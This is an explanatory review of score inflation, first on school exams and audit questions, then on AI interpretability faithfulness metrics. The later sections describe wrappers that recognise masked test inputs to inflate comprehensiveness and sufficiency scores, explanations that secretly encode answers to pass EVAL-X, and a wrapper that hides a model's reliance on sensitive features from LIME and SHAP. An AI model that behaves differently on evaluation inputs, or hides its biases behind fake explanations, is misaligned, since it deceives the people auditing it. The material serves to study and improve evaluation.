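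These comparisons alone can't show that the exams caused the differences, because states chose whether to adopt them. Phelps observes that low-scoring states were more likely to adopt them, and those states may have had more room to improve. The results are still evidence against assuming that pressure to raise a score produces only inflation. They are also consistent with the evidence of inflation, since a real gain of a few points can accompany a much larger gain on the official exam.

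### Whether lax security is to blame

Phelps offers a rival explanation for inflated scores, which goes back to John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia doctor. In 1987 Cannell reported that elementary students in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a radio show's fictional town where all the children are above average. Koretz says that Cannell got some details wrong but that later research confirmed his basic finding. Outdated norms explain part of the effect, because national achievement had risen since the publishers set the average.

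Cannell and Phelps mostly blame cheating. Districts bought these tests off the shelf and ran them without outside supervision. Staff could look at the questions beforehand, allow extra time, use the same form year after year and mark the tests themselves. With one exception, the tests in Cannell's data had no official consequences for students or schools. Phelps concludes that poor security inflates scores whatever the stakes, and that high stakes may even reduce inflation because they usually come with sealed booklets, outside monitors and new questions.

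Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "high-stakes". Phelps counts a test as high-stakes only if laws or regulations attach consequences to its results, whereas some of the researchers he criticises also counted tests that newspapers used to rank schools. The broader meaning better fits Campbell's law, which concerns pressure from any use of a number in social decisions. An administrator who wants to avoid embarrassment in the local paper has a reason to raise scores even if the test has no legal consequences.

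Phelps also used Cannell's figures to examine whether score inflation varied with test stakes and security. He estimated each state's inflation as its percentage points above the 50th percentile on commercial tests, minus its lead over the country as a whole on the national assessment. Inflation averaged 11.4 points in states with some high-stakes testing and 8.2 in those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. It averaged 10.6 points in states with lax security, 9.7 with moderate security and 8.9 with tight security.

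He then estimated the effects of several factors together, using the 20 states with complete data:

| Factor | Estimated effect on inflation (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One more percentile point on the national assessment | −0.55 | 0.002 |
| High-stakes testing in the state | −6.47 | 0.085 |
| One step tighter security (lax, moderate, tight) | +0.85 | 0.61 |
| New questions in rotation | +0.57 | 0.85 |

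The p-value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed arising by chance if the true effect were zero. High-stakes testing was associated with less inflation, but the association was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation, contrary to Phelps's theory, but the estimate is too uncertain to mean much. Phelps concedes that the data test the security theory poorly, because most states ran several exams and could choose which one to describe when Cannell asked about security.

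Phelps's clearest result, that low-achieving states had more score inflation, comes partly from how he calculates inflation. He subtracts a state's advantage on the national assessment to get his inflation figure, then compares that figure with the same national scores. Any error in the national scores makes the relationship more negative, as does any tendency of commercial tests to show smaller differences between states.

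Cheating inflates some scores, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. If teachers in the 1991 district had leaked questions or given extra time, students should have done worse on the parallel form, which had new questions and outside supervision. Scores also diverged in Texas and Kentucky on official state exams, the kind Phelps expects to be secure. Teachers can study the previous year's questions even when the current booklets are sealed.

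### Why familiar questions are easier

One California district did nearly what Koretz describes in his vocabulary example, where someone teaches applicants the 40 words on a test. In the early 1980s a court ordered the district to raise scores in schools with many minority students. Koretz recounts that the district put words from its vocabulary exam, along with their synonyms, into the new curriculum. A reviewer found that this had compromised well over half of the exam. Students gained much less on another form of the same test. The other subjects had neither compromised questions nor inflated gains, so a general improvement in the schools is unlikely to explain the vocabulary scores.

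Most coaching relies on looser resemblances between practice and test questions. Koretz and Béguin describe a 2004 experiment by Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless with mathematics questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for admission to graduate school. Questions with the same content as an earlier question were generally easier if they also shared its style.

Questions that looked like earlier ones but had different content were generally the hardest. Koretz and Béguin suggest that people may have focused on the familiar style and overlooked the content. If that is right, coaching could make some questions harder, and an audit that mixed such questions with other unfamiliar ones might overstate score inflation.

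Neal explains why such resemblances between exams recur even when everyone involved is competent. Suppose a city gives an entirely new exam in 2011 and another in 2012. If scores rise, the students may know more or the second exam may have been easier, and no one can tell which from the results alone. Testing agencies therefore reuse some questions, often 20% or more of the previous year's, or try questions out on other students first. A standard textbook advises them to make the reused questions a miniature of the whole exam. This makes comparisons between years more accurate but also turns last year's exam into excellent coaching material.

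Statistical screening also encourages writers to reuse formats. Agencies keep questions that give consistent results across students, so a writer who finds a format that passes has good reason to use it again. Neal argues that when the stakes are high, teachers can exploit the same features that make a low-stakes exam reliable.

### How much commercial coaching adds

Phelps reports a review by Becker (1990) of coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Across 21 published comparison studies, coaching raised scores by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (about 9 points) on the verbal section and 0.16 (about 16 points) on the mathematics section. Practice on sample questions had more influence than any other feature of the coaching that Becker examined, while the length of a course did not strongly predict its effect.

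Better-controlled studies of coaching tend to find smaller effects. According to Powers (1993), whom Phelps also cites, most of the remaining gain comes from familiarity with the format, which lets students work faster and reach more questions. Students can get that familiarity from free practice material. They also tend to score higher the second time they take the SAT, even without coaching, so a company that compares its customers' scores before and after a course will overstate the benefit.

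Phelps takes these small effects as evidence that coaching cannot explain much inflation. They suggest that a few weeks of learning tricks will not raise a score much on a well-known exam. But the mathematics gap among students who took both tests in the 1991 district was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, more than twice the SAT effect. Teachers there had years to adapt and could change what they taught as well as how students answered, so we can infer little about that kind of reallocation from short courses.

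Inflation also matters less for some uses of a score than for others. Neal argues that GRE scores can still rank applicants correctly, even if every score is too high, as long as abler students find test-taking tricks at least as easy to learn as other students do. But in schools, the purpose of judging teachers by results is to improve their teaching, so hours spent on tricks defeat that purpose even if schools are still ranked correctly.

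### Audit questions inside the exam

A separate audit test is often hard to find. Koretz and Béguin note that the national assessment covers only three grades and is not given every year. It may also exclude different students than a state exam does, and it uses a different score scale. They instead propose self-monitoring assessments, which mix audit questions into the official exam. Tests of AI models could use the same approach.

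The two main kinds of audit question are content audit items, which cover something important that the exam normally leaves out, and style audit items, which cover the usual content in an unusual way. If an exam always shows lines that slope upwards, a style audit item might show one that slopes downwards. Another might test Pythagoras' theorem with a triangle whose short sides are 4 and 5, where memorised ratios don't help.

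Designers first have to decide what the exam is meant to measure. They then look for repetition across several years' papers, marking guides and test-preparation books. Repeated details are fairly easy to spot, but fine-grained omissions are harder because the designer has to keep the whole subject in mind to notice what never appears. Teachers need those omissions in order to reallocate teaching time, because they have to take it from something.

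#### Finding a baseline

Audit questions may be harder than ordinary ones for reasons that have nothing to do with coaching, so a gap between them proves little without a baseline. Koretz and Béguin set out the problem using a standard statistical model of exam questions:

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) × exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the student's proficiency, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones, and γ is the probability of guessing the answer.

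If an ordinary question and an audit question both have α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.2, a student with θ = 0 has a 60% chance of getting either one right. If good teaching raises θ to 0.5, the chance rises to about 70% on both. Coaching might instead leave θ at 0 and lower the ordinary question's difficulty, β, to −0.5. The student then has about a 70% chance on the ordinary question but still 60% on the audit question. A gap that opens between questions that used to be equally hard is therefore a sign of inflation.

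Adding the audit questions too late can easily hide this sign. Exam agencies assume that a reused question stays equally difficult, so they would record the coached student's proficiency as 0.5. If the audit question first appears that year, the agency sees a supposedly stronger student with only a 60% chance of answering it. The agency therefore builds the past inflation into its scale and concludes that the question has a difficulty of 0.5, when its true difficulty is 0.

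#### The five designs

Koretz and Béguin's five designs differ mainly in how they deal with this problem:

| Design | When audit questions enter | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, static | In the first year, with the same set repeated | Difficulty is known before any coaching | Nobody yet knows which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn the audit questions |
| Initial, dynamic | Several sets in the first year, used in turn afterwards | Harder to prepare for | Designers still have to guess the patterns in advance |
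| Added later | After two or more years | Can target coaching that is already happening | Earlier inflation may go undetected |
| Combined | One set in the first year and more later | The first set links later ones to the original scale | Takes up space, and fails if coaching reaches the first set |
| Added later, with outside students | At any time, after students elsewhere have taken both kinds of question | Restores a common scale | Expensive, and the outside students may differ or not try |

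The last design again raises the problem of motivation. Koretz and Béguin recall a trial in which most high-school students left difficult written-answer questions blank. Auditors often use written-answer questions so that students can't eliminate wrong options. If the outside students skip these questions, they will seem harder than they are, and the audit will underestimate inflation.

Without a common scale, researchers can still check whether the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions is larger in schools that are more likely to have coached, even if they do not know how large the gap should be. Koretz and Barron tried a version of this in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. Kentucky reused some of its questions, so they checked whether schools with larger score gains did relatively worse on new ones.

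Koretz and Béguin report that schools with larger gains did modestly worse on new questions in three of four mathematics comparisons, but they found no relationship in reading. The method probably missed some inflation because the new questions, which were not designed as an audit, resembled the old ones, so preparing for the old questions would have helped with the new ones.

#### The first trials

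The first purpose-built trials came out of the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011), a five-year research project funded by the US government. New York's education department supplied data and let the researchers test new exam designs. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports three trials with mathematics exams in three grades. The researchers chose a setting where earlier work had already documented score inflation, so the trials tested whether audit questions could detect known inflation.

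In many of the trials, the gap between ordinary and audit questions varied with factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation and inflation. One was whether a student had scored just below the "Proficient" mark the year before, which makes sense because a few extra points for such a student can improve a school's official results. Another was school poverty, though it had been almost unrelated to the fall on Test C in the 1991 district.

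The researchers say the trials had severe conservative biases, meaning that the design tended to hide inflation. Koretz and Béguin's earlier analysis shows that this can happen when audit questions are introduced after years of coaching, or when they are so similar to ordinary questions that coaching helps with both. These biases make the positive results more convincing. However, several comparisons found no sign of inflation, and the researchers call for more work on how to write audit questions. Because inflation was already known to exist in this setting, those null results mean that a small gap on an audit cannot yet rule it out.

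Koretz and Béguin also foresee political resistance, because everyone in the system benefits from rising scores and audit questions can only leave the gains as they are or make them look smaller. They think using audit questions will require a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in the results. Neal would rather use separate exams to track achievement over time and to judge educators. The first would have low stakes and reuse questions. The second would have no repeated questions and use formats that are hard to predict. It could not show whether students knew more than the year before, but it could still rank the students who took it, and Neal argues that this is enough to compare their teachers.

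## Raising a faithfulness score without changing the explanation

Researchers can deliberately inflate a model's faithfulness scores, so they know exactly what caused the increase. In 2023, Hsia and colleagues did this on the ERASER benchmark while leaving the model's predictions and explanations on ordinary text almost unchanged. They raised both comprehensiveness, which measures how much confidence the model loses when the explanation's words are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how well its confidence holds up when only those words remain.

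### How the wrapper works

The method exploits how odd masked text looks. Deleting the explanation's words from "I like this movie. The acting is great." leaves "I this movie. The", and the deleted words alone are "like acting is great." Neither looks like a normal review, so a classifier can learn to distinguish both kinds of fragment from whole reviews.

Hsia and colleagues trained such a classifier, which they call a case detector. They gave it every training text in three versions: the full text, only the words the explanation selected, and the remaining words. For the two kinds of fragment, the detector also had to identify the label the model gave the full text. Film reviews have two labels, so there are five cases: the full review, and each kind of fragment with each label. Different explanation methods select different words, so each pairing of a model with an explanation method needed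 its own detector.

The wrapper combines the detector with the original model:

- For a whole review, it outputs the original model's answer.
- For the explanation's words from a positive review, it sets the confidence in "positive" to 1.
- For the leftovers from a positive review, it sets the confidence in "positive" to 0.

The wrapper works the same way on negative reviews. In Hsia and colleagues' figures for the example review, the model is 0.7 confident on the full text, 0.8 on the explanation's words (rather than the 0.65 assumed earlier) and 0.4 on the remaining words. The wrapper changes the last two figures to 1 and 0. This raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7 and sufficiency from 0.1 to 0.3, but a user who sees the review, the verdict and the highlighted words would see no difference.

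### Why the two scores cannot add up to more than 1

Adding the definitions together cancels the model's confidence on the full text:

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = [f(e) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f(x without e)] = f(e) − f(x without e)

Both remaining terms lie between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 only if the model's confidence is 1 when given the explanation's words and 0 when given the leftover words. The wrapper outputs those values, so the sum in the example rises from 0.4 to 1.

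The model's original confidence, f(x), determines how this maximum is split between the two scores. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed f(x), and sufficiency cannot exceed 1 − f(x). A more confident model therefore has a higher limit on comprehensiveness and a lower one on sufficiency, whatever the quality of its explanations. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) describes a similar problem with another family of removal scores. The highest and lowest possible scores depend on how each model works, so comparisons between models can mislead. The paper proposes a normalised score, though it is slow to compute.

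### What happened to the scores

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five datasets, with the top-rated 10% of words as the explanation. The models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. These are the results for film reviews:

| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (the weight the network gives each word) | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
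| Integrated gradients (the output's sensitivity to each word) | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The model's F1 score, a measure of how well it classifies reviews, was 92.4 throughout. Sufficiency had little room to rise because the model was already 85.8% confident, on average, when it saw only the explanation's words. With those words removed, its average confidence was still 77.7%, so comprehensiveness had far more room to rise.

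Random words have no connection to the model's reasoning, yet with the wrapper they scored 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. The paper reports identical figures for random words on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which suggests a copying error. Its separate figures for the model's confidence imply that random words scored about 0.05 on film reviews without the wrapper, not 0.01. The conclusion doesn't depend on these figures, because on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the wrapper raised the score for random words from 0.10 to 0.75, while no real method scored above 0.31 without it.

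The sum of the two scores reached its maximum of 1.00 in one case, LIME on BoolQ, where it had been 0.16. In the other cases it fell short, usually because the detectors made mistakes. Their accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8%, but they recognised 99% of whole texts on average, so the system's ordinary predictions hardly changed. F1 stayed the same on three datasets and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other two.

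### What the wrapper proves

The inflated scores are correct in a narrow sense, because the wrapped system does lose its confidence when the words are removed. But this doesn't show how the system processes a whole review. An audit that used only whole reviews would find almost no change, so the transfer ratio would be about zero.

One such case proves that a high score need not mean a better explanation, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Hsia and colleagues trained the detector on labelled fragments and chose the wrapper's responses by hand, whereas ordinary training on whole reviews includes no fragments. The experiment is therefore not evidence that hidden detectors are the reason published scores are high. Hsia and colleagues also acknowledge that detection may fail if an explanation method produces masked text that looks ordinary.

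They nevertheless conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks, because a benchmark should encourage people to optimise it, and doing so should lead to better technology, as competition to reduce errors on the ImageNet photographs did. The argument has less force when a researcher only compares explanation methods on one fixed model that nobody has trained to score well, although the model's reaction to unfamiliar text can still distort that comparison.

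In 2020 Slack and colleagues had already used a similar trick, building a wrapper that hid a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and a related method, SHAP. Hsia and colleagues distinguish such work, which manipulates explanations, from their own, which manipulates the leaderboard. They warn that someone could combine the two to hide a model's biases behind a fake explanation method with excellent scores.

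### Explanations that only encode the answer

The second target was EVAL-X, which *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced to detect a different problem. Some systems jointly train a selector network, which picks a few parts of the input as the explanation, and a predictor network, which classifies the input from those parts alone. The two networks can learn a code in which the choice of parts indicates the class. For example, the selector might pick a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one.

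Jethani and colleagues found that a system called L2X could classify 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly from a single pixel. Its selector had already identified the digit and chose a pixel whose position encoded it, and the predictor learned to decode that position. EVAL-X replaces the predictor with an independent evaluator, trained on inputs with a random half of their parts masked. The evaluator is not trained on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn the code. It classified 11.4% of the digits correctly from the pixels L2X selected, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. A sharp drop in accuracy under EVAL-X is therefore a sign of encoding.

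Hsia and colleagues devised two ways to encode a film-review model's prediction without causing that drop, which they set at 10%. Both methods first get the model's prediction, then search for words that will lead the evaluator to the same prediction.

One method uses simple word counts to pick the words most common in reviews with the predicted label relative to other reviews. The model's own accuracy was 92.5%. The evaluator's was 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with ten, which was enough to avoid detection, and 92.4% with a hundred.

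The other method runs the evaluator on single words until one produces the right verdict. With direct access to the evaluator, one word would be enough to match the model's accuracy, so an explanation that only encodes the answer could get a perfect score. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without access to the evaluator, by training four imitation evaluators on the same data and taking a majority vote. EVAL-X detected the encoding in explanations of ten words, where its accuracy was 80.0%, but not in those of 50 or more.

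The words chosen by counting can be good evidence for a label, as "terrible" is for a negative review, and EVAL-X is meant more for justifying a label than for explaining how a particular model chose it. But counting uses nothing about the model except its verdict, so a high score cannot be evidence of faithfulness. The words can also be poor evidence for the label. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the example "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." Here "terrible" points to the right verdict but doesn't describe the film.

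### A partial defence of EVAL-X

Puli and colleagues define encoding more precisely. Let a be the words an explanation shows and v their positions in the text. The explanation encodes if:

P(label | words a at v, and the explanation chose v) ≠ P(label | words a at v)

In an encoding explanation, the choice of words gives information about the label that the words themselves do not. Such an explanation provably cannot get the best possible EVAL-X score. This is compatible with Hsia and colleagues' result, because the proof concerns the probabilities an ideal evaluator would give, while Hsia and colleagues measured the accuracy of a trained one. An explanation can lead an evaluator to the right label without leading it to the right probabilities.

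The theorem is less reassuring when explanations have to be short, because they may be unable to achieve the best possible score. Puli and colleagues show this with images made of a colour and two animal photographs, where the colour determines which photograph decides the label. An explanation that shows only the deciding photograph hides the role of the colour, yet it scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, where higher is better. An explanation that always shows the same photograph is less informative but encodes nothing, and it scored −0.61. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding, which puts the first explanation at −0.87 and leaves the second at −0.61. STRIPE-X also relies on trained estimates, and errors in them can penalise an explanation that encodes nothing.

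Encoding also appeared without being planned. REAL-X, an explanation method that Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid encoding, learns to select parts of the input that score well with an evaluator like EVAL-X's. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one part of each image, it learned to show only the deciding photograph for every image in the dataset. This is more worrying than the hand-built schemes because it resulted from ordinary optimisation. However, the training changed only the explainer, not the model it explained, so the result is not evidence that models learn to react to masked text.

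Puli and colleagues found the same fault in Llama 3. They gave it invented reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked it for the sentiment and every word that had influenced its answer. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective described the film.

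### Repaired scores and continued use

Hsia and colleagues suggested looking for similar problems in computer vision. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes one example, Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong way of highlighting images that can outperform leading methods on existing scores. Fake-CAM's creators also proposed a score that detects it, but the survey describes the underlying problem of unfamiliar inputs as unsolved.

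Several fixes are meant to make the altered inputs less unusual. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and never remove a larger share of the input during testing than during fine-tuning. To check their score, they damaged good explanations by known amounts and found that it ranked them more accurately than earlier scores did. This is a good check for accidental errors, but none of the explanations came from a system built to raise the score. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) instead tests whether explanations are sensitive to adversarial changes, which alter the text less abruptly than deletion does. A detector that looks for gaps would probably have more trouble recognising those inputs.

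A repair can also inflate scores in a new way. In "soft" versions of the two scores, the tester keeps or removes each word at random, with a probability set by its importance rating. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours methods that rate everything highly. Suppose one method rates every word of a 20-word review 0.25 and another rates every word 0.7. Neither identifies the important words, but the second will usually score better on sufficiency because the test keeps 14 of its words on average, compared with five for the first. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's ratings to a power chosen so that the test keeps the same number of words on average for every method. To keep ten words here, the powers would be 0.5 and about 1.9. When they compared explanation methods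 this way on Llama and Mistral models, none was consistently best on sufficiency.

The original scores remain in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses versions that record whether the model's prediction changes rather than how much confidence it loses, and has each method mask the same number of words. The wrapper would also get the highest scores on these versions whenever its detector was right, because it keeps the prediction on the explanation's words and reverses it on the remaining words.

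Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare comprehensiveness and sufficiency with infidelity, which measures how badly importance ratings predict changes in the output. They prove that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between them must be justified by how people will use the explanation. They also express many such scores in a common form that depends only on a fixed model's outputs for the original input and a set of comparison inputs. A better formula therefore cannot stop a wrapper by itself, because as long as a system can recognise the comparison inputs, its designer can choose the outputs that the formula rewards.

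## Experiments that train models on masked or altered inputs

Some interpretability tests mask words in a text and measure how far the model's confidence falls. Training the model on texts with masked words makes gaps familiar, so a fall in confidence is more likely to reflect the loss of the words. However, this training also gives the model practice with the same kind of change used in the test. Researchers have tried several forms of it since 2018.

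### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The researchers then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a uniform average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If the removed pixels were the informative ones, the new network has little left to learn from and its accuracy drops sharply. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each version of the data. None of the three basic methods, which included integrated gradients, beat a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

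Retraining on masked images makes the network familiar with missing pixels but introduces other distortions. Zheng and colleagues point to a problem that Rong and colleagues identified in 2022. The pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class, because the explanation method selected those pixels after the original network had already recognised the image. A new network can learn to classify images from the shape of the removed region, which keeps its accuracy high and makes a good explanation look bad.

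*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a different leak. Many explanations give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. Suppose a network treats fur as weak evidence for cats and strong evidence for dogs. In a picture of a cat, fur may get a negative score because it favours dogs. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so the fur stays in pictures of cats but disappears from pictures of dogs. A network retrained on these pictures can learn that anything with fur is a cat.

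When Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, integrated gradients beat two simpler methods on all three small image collections. They find this more credible than ROAR's results because integrated gradients has stronger theoretical support. But on a large transformer network, integrated gradients did about as badly as a random ranking, and they attribute this to the explanation method rather than the test. They offer a plausible mechanism each time, but their expectation about which method should win is much weaker evidence that the test works than a comparison with a known answer would be.

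Cai and colleagues also propose retraining only the network's final layer, which leaves most of the original network intact and is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

### Random masks

Masks chosen at random carry no information about the class, so they avoid both leaks. Hase and colleagues used them to train the model they were going to test. For each text in a training batch, they added a copy that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words and had the same label. They trained ten BERT models on each dataset this way and ten without the masked copies. Adding the copies lowered accuracy on whole texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

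Because they scored explanations on both groups of models, their results show directly what masked training does to the numbers. These are some of the scores, in percentage points, with higher being better for both:

| Dataset | Explanation | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, masked copies | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
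| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 | −20.0 | −27.1 |
| SNLI | Integrated gradients | 34.0 | 43.2 | −43.8 | −32.9 |
| SNLI | Random search | 87.4 | 84.6 | 1.5 | −15.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 | −2.2 | 1.6 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 | −20.8 | −9.1 |
| BoolQ | Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Random search tries up to about 1,000 arbitrary selections of words and keeps the one that scores best. Across five datasets and eight ways of finding explanations, comprehensiveness was lower for models trained on masked inputs than for ordinary models in 39 of 40 cases. Hase and colleagues think the ordinary models' scores were too high because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some set of words that sends the confidence to 0 or 1. A search for the best explanation then partly finds words that have this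 effect by accident. They warn against preferring ordinary models because those models seem easier to explain.

The fall in comprehensiveness may have another cause. The masked copies kept their original labels, so training also taught the models to give the same answers when words are missing, which by itself lowers comprehensiveness. The results therefore rule out inflation of comprehensiveness but don't show that the new scores are accurate.

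Of the two scores, sufficiency is closer to this training, since both show the model a few words and look for the original answer. If the training had simply taught models to score well on the test, sufficiency should have risen everywhere. It rose for all eight methods on BoolQ but fell for seven of the eight on SNLI, where the ordinary models had been surprisingly confident about fragments. These results fit better with the training having corrected how models handle fragments than with it having taught them to score well.

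### Masked fine-tuning

Some erasure tests remove words step by step until nothing remains, so they need a model that can cope with any amount of masking. Madsen and colleagues designed masked fine-tuning for this purpose in 2024. They started from RoBERTa, a language model that had learned by filling in blanks, and applied the same procedure to 16 text-classification datasets:

1. Half of the texts in each training batch stay whole. For each of the others, the program draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the words at random.
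2. The validation data, which show when to stop training, contain a whole copy and a randomly masked copy of each text.
3. After training, a statistical test checks whether texts masked according to an explanation are still familiar to the model.
4. To score the explanation, the researchers mask the words it ranks highest (the top 10%, for example), compute a new ranking for what is left, mask the next batch and continue until no words remain. They compare the model's accuracy along the way with its accuracy under random masking.

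Training on masked texts alone reduced ordinary accuracy and often failed to converge. Models trained with half the texts in each batch unmasked matched the average accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, but needed roughly twice as many passes through the data.

Fully masked texts provide a simple check on the result. Only their length is left, so a model should do at least as well on them as it would by always guessing the most common label. The models trained with masks reached that level, but the ordinary models did worse.

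#### The in-distribution test

The statistical test, MaSF, calculates how unusual each of the model's internal activations is on a test text compared with its values on the validation data. It then combines the resulting probabilities into a single p-value, using methods that limit false alarms. A p-value below 0.05 marks the masked texts as out-of-distribution.

Texts masked according to the various explanations generally passed the in-distribution test after masked fine-tuning, but often failed it after ordinary fine-tuning. The failures were less clear on BoolQ, which Madsen and colleagues suspect is because a small training set left the model's earlier knowledge of the mask symbol partly intact. They acknowledge that a pass cannot prove that inputs are in-distribution, because it only means the test found no difference.

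The test also doesn't show how the model handles masked texts. Because the validation data include masked texts, a model can pass if its activations on masked test texts resemble those on other masked texts, even if they differ from its activations on whole texts.

#### Scores above 100%

To turn the accuracy curves into one number, Madsen and colleagues use this ratio:

relative score = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy on fully masked text)

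A score of zero means that the explanation did no better than random masking. These are their results for SST2, a dataset of short extracts from film reviews, beside earlier results from recursive ROAR, which retrains the model and recomputes the ranking after each removal:

| Explanation | Masked fine-tuning (%) | Recursive ROAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 |
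| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | – |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – |

Leave-one-out ranks each word by the effect of masking it alone. An absolute ranking uses only the size of a word's effect, while a signed ranking also separates words that support the answer from words that count against it. A signed ranking can score above 100% because the formula uses the model's performance with no words as the minimum, and a model can do worse than that.

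Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at some level of random masking and 50% of the time on fully masked text. The formula then treats 30 points as the largest possible loss. In "dull plot, great acting", masking only the supporting word, "great", leaves "dull", and the model switches to the wrong verdict. If this happens often enough to lower accuracy to 20%, the loss is 60 points, or 200% of the supposed maximum. For this reason, Madsen and colleagues also report the plain area between the curves.

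### What the masked fine-tuning scores leave out

Madsen and colleagues did not score explanations on models with ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that masked inputs are out-of-distribution for such models, which makes the score invalid. Their choice is consistent with that argument, but without those scores they cannot measure the gain from training on masked inputs, which is the denominator of a transfer ratio. The difference between 26.1 and 40.4 cannot be used instead, because it compares two procedures applied to differently trained models. They also call that comparison imperfect, partly because recursive ROAR leaks the correct labels.

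They nevertheless claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, and list the missing comparison as a limitation. Hase and colleagues' results show why that comparison would have been useful. Even if one of the two scores is invalid, the difference between them shows how much the score depends on training.

The highest score in the table, 187.3%, also belongs to an explanation that Madsen and colleagues optimised for the score, using beam search. The search tries masking each remaining word, keeps the ten most damaging sequences so far and repeats until no words remain. The result mainly shows how high the score can go on this model.

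Leave-one-out has a milder form of the same advantage because it ranks words using the same operation as the test. Madsen and colleagues expected masking-based methods to do best, since the model now supports masking. They see it as a strength that explanations can be optimised for the score. It would be one if the score were valid, but if the model reacts to masks in some peculiar way, the search will find explanations that fit that reaction.

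### Repair or coaching

Madsen and colleagues compare their method, masked fine-tuning, to multi-task learning, where one task is classifying whole texts and the other is coping with masks. The model may learn one process that serves both tasks. It then reads the remaining words of a masked review much as it would read them in a whole one, so its reaction to masking reveals something about its ordinary reading. Alternatively, the model may learn two processes and use the mask symbol to choose between them, as Hsia and colleagues' hand-built wrapper did. Its reaction to masking then need not reflect how it reads whole texts. The training objective allows either outcome because it depends only on the final answers. Madsen and colleagues say masked fine-tuning works because language models have far more parameters than they need. However, this spare capacity also leaves room for a separate process.

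Random masks make the crudest coaching unlikely. Unlike the wrapper's detector, a model that sees only random masks cannot learn which words an explanation will identify. It does best by predicting the label from the remaining words.

Training on randomly masked inputs can still make scores misleading. For example, a model might judge complete reviews entirely by the star rating at the end. Random masks often hide the rating, so the model also learns to judge reviews by their adjectives when the rating is missing. Masking the rating then lowers its confidence only slightly, and an explanation that correctly names the rating gets a poor score. The score now measures which words are informative about the label instead of which words this model uses. Hase and colleagues raise a similar objection to EVAL-X, because its evaluator is a separate model.

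Natural edits would help to separate the two readings. A tester could change "great" to "dull", or rewrite the sentence so that it expresses no opinion, without using a mask symbol. If training made a genuine repair, the words that matter most under masking and under natural edits should agree more closely than they did before training. There is no reason to expect closer agreement if the model learned a separate process for masked text. This agreement is more informative than whether scores rise under natural edits, because a genuine repair can leave those scores unchanged. Both teams scored explanations by masking alone, so their results don't settle the question.

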